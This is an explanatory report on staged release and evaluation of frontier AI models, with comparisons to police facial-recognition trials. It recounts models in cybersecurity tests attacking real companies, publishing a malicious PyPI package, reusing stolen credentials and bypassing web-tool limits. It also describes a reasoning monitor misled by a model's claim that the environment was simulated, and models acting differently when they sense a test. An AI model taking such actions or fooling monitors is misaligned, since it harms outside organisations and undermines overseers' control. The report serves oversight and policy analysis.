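| Stage | Who uses the model | What the company can do when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and their agents | Stop the model and cut its connections |
| Restricted access | Vetted organisations | Withdraw access and ask partners what happened |
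| General release | Anyone with an account | Block requests, close accounts or withdraw the model |
| Published weights | Anyone, without the company's knowledge | Very little |

### Tests that reached real systems

The Court of Appeal held in *Bridges* that a police force has the same equality duty during a trial as at any other time. AI companies learned in 2026 that a test can also harm outsiders who don't know about it.

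On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, the task was to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the test machines were online because Anthropic and its supplier, Irregular, had misunderstood each other.

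- The fictional company in one test shared a name with a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
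- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything.

In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, partly because the models' written reasoning described the internet as simulated. It changed its assessment in September, after researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. It also found that the research model usually kept attacking when re-run, so that model's original decision to stop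 may have been luck. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have relied on the model's own account to make strong claims about what the model believed. The "confirmed" alerts in South Wales had a similar weakness because they rested on operators' judgement.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) adds less serious cases. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed tokens and fees that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the impact minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders cannot easily check that judgement.

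*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic, because many customers will connect the released model to the web. German police accepted a similar trade-off at Südkreuz station when they tested cameras without stopping anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a measure with smaller drawbacks, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden) monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The easiest precaution is to check, before the test begins, whether the test machine can reach the internet.

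### What the law makes companies report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It gives developers of the largest models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The Act covers four kinds of incident:

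- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

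California's law probably did not require Anthropic to report any of its incidents, since the company described no deaths or injuries and found no attempt at concealment. Whether the incidents met the EU definition would depend largely on whether a break-in at a company counts as serious harm to property. Anthropic published the cases anyway, but a developer that wanted to keep such cases private might have had no legal duty to disclose them.

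The reporting deadlines also start on the day a company learns of an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring could learn of a break-in after seven months and still report it on time. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring companies to look for incidents, for instance by scanning the records of every test with internet access within a week.

California's Act requires the largest developers to regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

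### Outside assessors and what they may publish

OpenAI says outside groups have tested early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model is not enough. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use.

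In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the terms. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Two of them published their own conditions, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

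| Assessor | Scope | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
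| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

METR will also examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He praises the choice of assessors but says the scheme does not meet the pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September.

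Altman had promised "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its staff. The company replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

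Outside assessors can have good access to evidence that the public doesn't see. In November, METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could help rival developers move faster. That is a better reason than most, because publishing it could speed up the race that the assessors worry about. Police evaluators rarely had this problem. Davies and colleagues published their alert counts for South Wales, so anyone can redo the sums.

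Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what assessors could publish, and that experts worry about companies choosing their own reviewers. In METR's earlier study of four companies, any company, including one with embarrassing results, could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR says that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it fought redactions.

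Nobody has settled who should pay for independent evaluation of AI models. Anthropic's conditions for an evaluator's independence include holding no equity in the company under review. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and Accenture, a consulting firm that will evaluate its models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It is fair to ask how independent Accenture can be on those terms. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

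British forces also had one laboratory that tested rival products on the same footage. AI companies have no equivalent. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told a conference in October that evaluations are hard to compare because their methods are inconsistent.

### Most flags will be false

Suppose a company monitors 10 million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. Its monitor has the error rates from the earlier police example, so it catches 89 per cent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.017 per cent of the others.

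- Correct flags: 100 × 0.89 = 89
- False flags: 9,999,900 × 0.00017 = 1,700
- Precision: 89 ÷ 1,789 = 5 per cent

Nineteen flags in 20 are false, although the monitor wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in nearly 6,000. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be 19 times lower. If the company closed every flagged account automatically, it would punish about 1,700 innocent users to stop 89 guilty ones.

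The arithmetic of false alarms carries over exactly, but an AI company has a much better second check than a police force. An operator beside a busy street has a few seconds to compare two pictures, while a human or automated reviewer can read a whole conversation without anyone having to stop an innocent person. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its own tests and training for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million. Claude then read the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents that the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. So many false alarms would make a street operation useless, but here they used only computing time.

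If a second monitor had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would keep 79 of the 89 correct flags and almost none of the 1,700 false ones. The mistakes are likely to be related, though, because both monitors process the same text. Unlike scanning test records, scanning customers' conversations also means that the company examines private text and may interrupt legitimate work.

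### Counting what monitoring misses

In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic discovered this by accident in August, when staff gathering records for METR found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed.

Developers need planted cases for the same reason police forces need seeded tests. Anthropic did something similar when it ran its monitors on the incidents it had found.

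| Monitor | Result on the three main incidents |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Caught this behaviour reliably |
| Cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Safeguards on Claude's automatic coding mode | Would have blocked two |
| Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 |

The last monitor failed because it treated as true the claim, in the reasoning it read, that the environment was simulated. It would therefore have missed the most worrying of the three models. A monitor that saw only the model's actions could not have been misled in this way, but it would lose evidence of intent.

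Catching three out of three is encouraging but proves little, because a monitor that catches only 37 per cent of such cases would still catch three in a row one time in 20. The incidents already found are also probably the easier ones to spot. A company needs to test its monitor on dozens of cases planted by people who did not build it, including attempts to disguise what is happening. METR has run one such exercise with OpenAI and plans another.

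### What a clean small stage can show

If a company sees no incidents among n users, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. The same rule limited what Essex Police could claim from months without a false alert. For 10,000 users the limit is three in 10,000, so a release to that many users without an incident does not rule out 300,000 incidents among a billion users, though it does not predict that many.

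Project Glasswing had about 200 partners. Even if none of them misused the model, up to 1.5 per cent of similar organisations might. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need such tools, and 1.5 per cent of 200,000 is 3,000. Even this calculation overstates what the small stage can show about a wider release, because Anthropic vetted the 200 partners and could not vet the general public so closely.

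Small stages are good at finding common problems. A problem that affects one organisation in 100 has an 87 per cent chance of appearing at least once among 200. During Glasswing, the model found flaws faster than partners and software maintainers could check and fix them, which a laboratory test of the model would not have shown.

A company can also use the rule to decide how fast to grow. If it multiplies its users by ten after each stage without an incident, it can go from 10,000 users to a billion in five steps, but it risks up to 30 incidents at the next stage, whatever size it started from (3/n × 10n). If it doubles its users instead, it risks up to six. Thirty incidents may be tolerable if each is a leaked password that somebody notices and changes. If one incident could kill thousands of people, no schedule of steps is slow enough, and the company needs evidence that doesn't depend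 on waiting for an incident. It can hire experts to try to get the model to help with an attack, and test whether the model has the ability at all.

### Keeping records and deleting them

South Wales Police deleted unmatched faces almost immediately, which protected the privacy of passers-by but left the force unable to check its software for bias. AI companies face the same conflict between privacy and monitoring, though the details differ.

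A company can count conversations without keeping their text, so it can delete the text and still have the total it needs to calculate rates. But it can't then search those old conversations with a better monitor. Anthropic found the January incident in August and the April ones in July, and could not have found any of them if it had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days. Those transcripts came from the company's own tests, so keeping them did not reduce any customer's privacy.

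Customers' text can include medical questions, legal advice and unpublished code. For its Mythos models, Anthropic keeps this text for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It is also introducing a system that runs automated monitoring on text stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, some vetted security customers can continue to use the models without Anthropic keeping their text. Storing the text with the customer is a reasonable compromise for a bank or a hospital, but it works less well if the customer is misusing the model, because that customer then holds the evidence.

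A company could also ask some customers for permission to keep their conversations for longer, as the National Physical Laboratory did with volunteers' faces. These customers would not represent people who intend harm, but the company could use their conversations to measure how often a new monitor wrongly flags ordinary users.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A facial recognition system does one job, and evaluators can measure both of its kinds of error, false matches and missed matches, in a few days. A frontier model does thousands of jobs and has no single list of correct answers to test against. Anthropic's checks before release did not predict misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's, because none included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no legitimate solution. The company has added that test and expects that other gaps remain. The triggers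 police forces use for retesting are also harder to apply to a frontier model, because a customer can give it a new purpose by typing a sentence.

Someone who finds wording that gets past a model's safeguards can post it online, and thousands of people can use it that evening. A wanted man who pulls his hood up to avoid facial recognition helps only himself. An error rate measured on last month's conversations may therefore be out of date in a way that the NPL's 89 per cent is not.

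A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a camera works the same way whether the person walking past is a volunteer or a suspect. Apollo Research counts this among the main limits of testing a finished model. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for the real world. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

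A police force can end a facial recognition deployment by withdrawing its van, and a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 after a US export control order, and later restored it for a group of American organisations with the government's approval. But a developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. Switching off a model also does not undo what it has already done, such as the installation of the malicious package on 15 systems.

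**Duties.** Most AI developers are private companies, so they are not bound by an equality duty like the one South Wales Police breached. The people affected by Anthropic's models were not its customers and, like the shoppers in Cardiff, had agreed to nothing, but they could not make an equality argument like Edward Bridges's.

### Releasing early or waiting

One argument for releasing models widely and early is that it gives more defenders time to prepare. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and that those companies might release them without safeguards. If that is right, a small hospital outside the programme gains little when a company holds its model back. It faces the same attackers a few months later, with less time to prepare than the 200 organisations Anthropic chose. Wide use also exposes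 faults that nobody thought to test for, just as police learned how their laptops performed in a crowd by using them on the street.

There is also reason to be suspicious when a company announces that its product is too dangerous to sell. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's announcement with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI warned of misuse and held back the full version, and the warning gave the model plenty of publicity. Nine months later, OpenAI released the full version after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. But the false alarm over GPT-2 is weak evidence about the warning over Mythos Preview, because GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs, while Mythos Preview helped its first users find thousands of serious flaws in working software.

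Those flaws are also the best argument for waiting. If maintainers cannot fix them as quickly as a model finds them, wide release would help attackers find flaws that are still unrepaired. A delay helps only if defenders use it, and Anthropic said in June that it was trying to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Caution also disrupts the companies' own work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic reassigned some teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. Unlike Essex Police's pause, this one therefore had conditions for ending.

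Which argument is stronger depends on the harm. Wrong answers, clumsy refusals and confusing products are common, visible and fixable, and a company will learn about them fastest from many users. A large cyberattack or a biological weapon is rare and its harm cannot be undone, so evidence from users would come too late. The same model can pose both kinds of risk, so Anthropic's two versions make sense, with the public getting most of the model's abilities early and vetted specialists getting the rest. This approach depends on safeguards that withstand people trying to break them. A developer that publishes weights cannot use it, because anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away.
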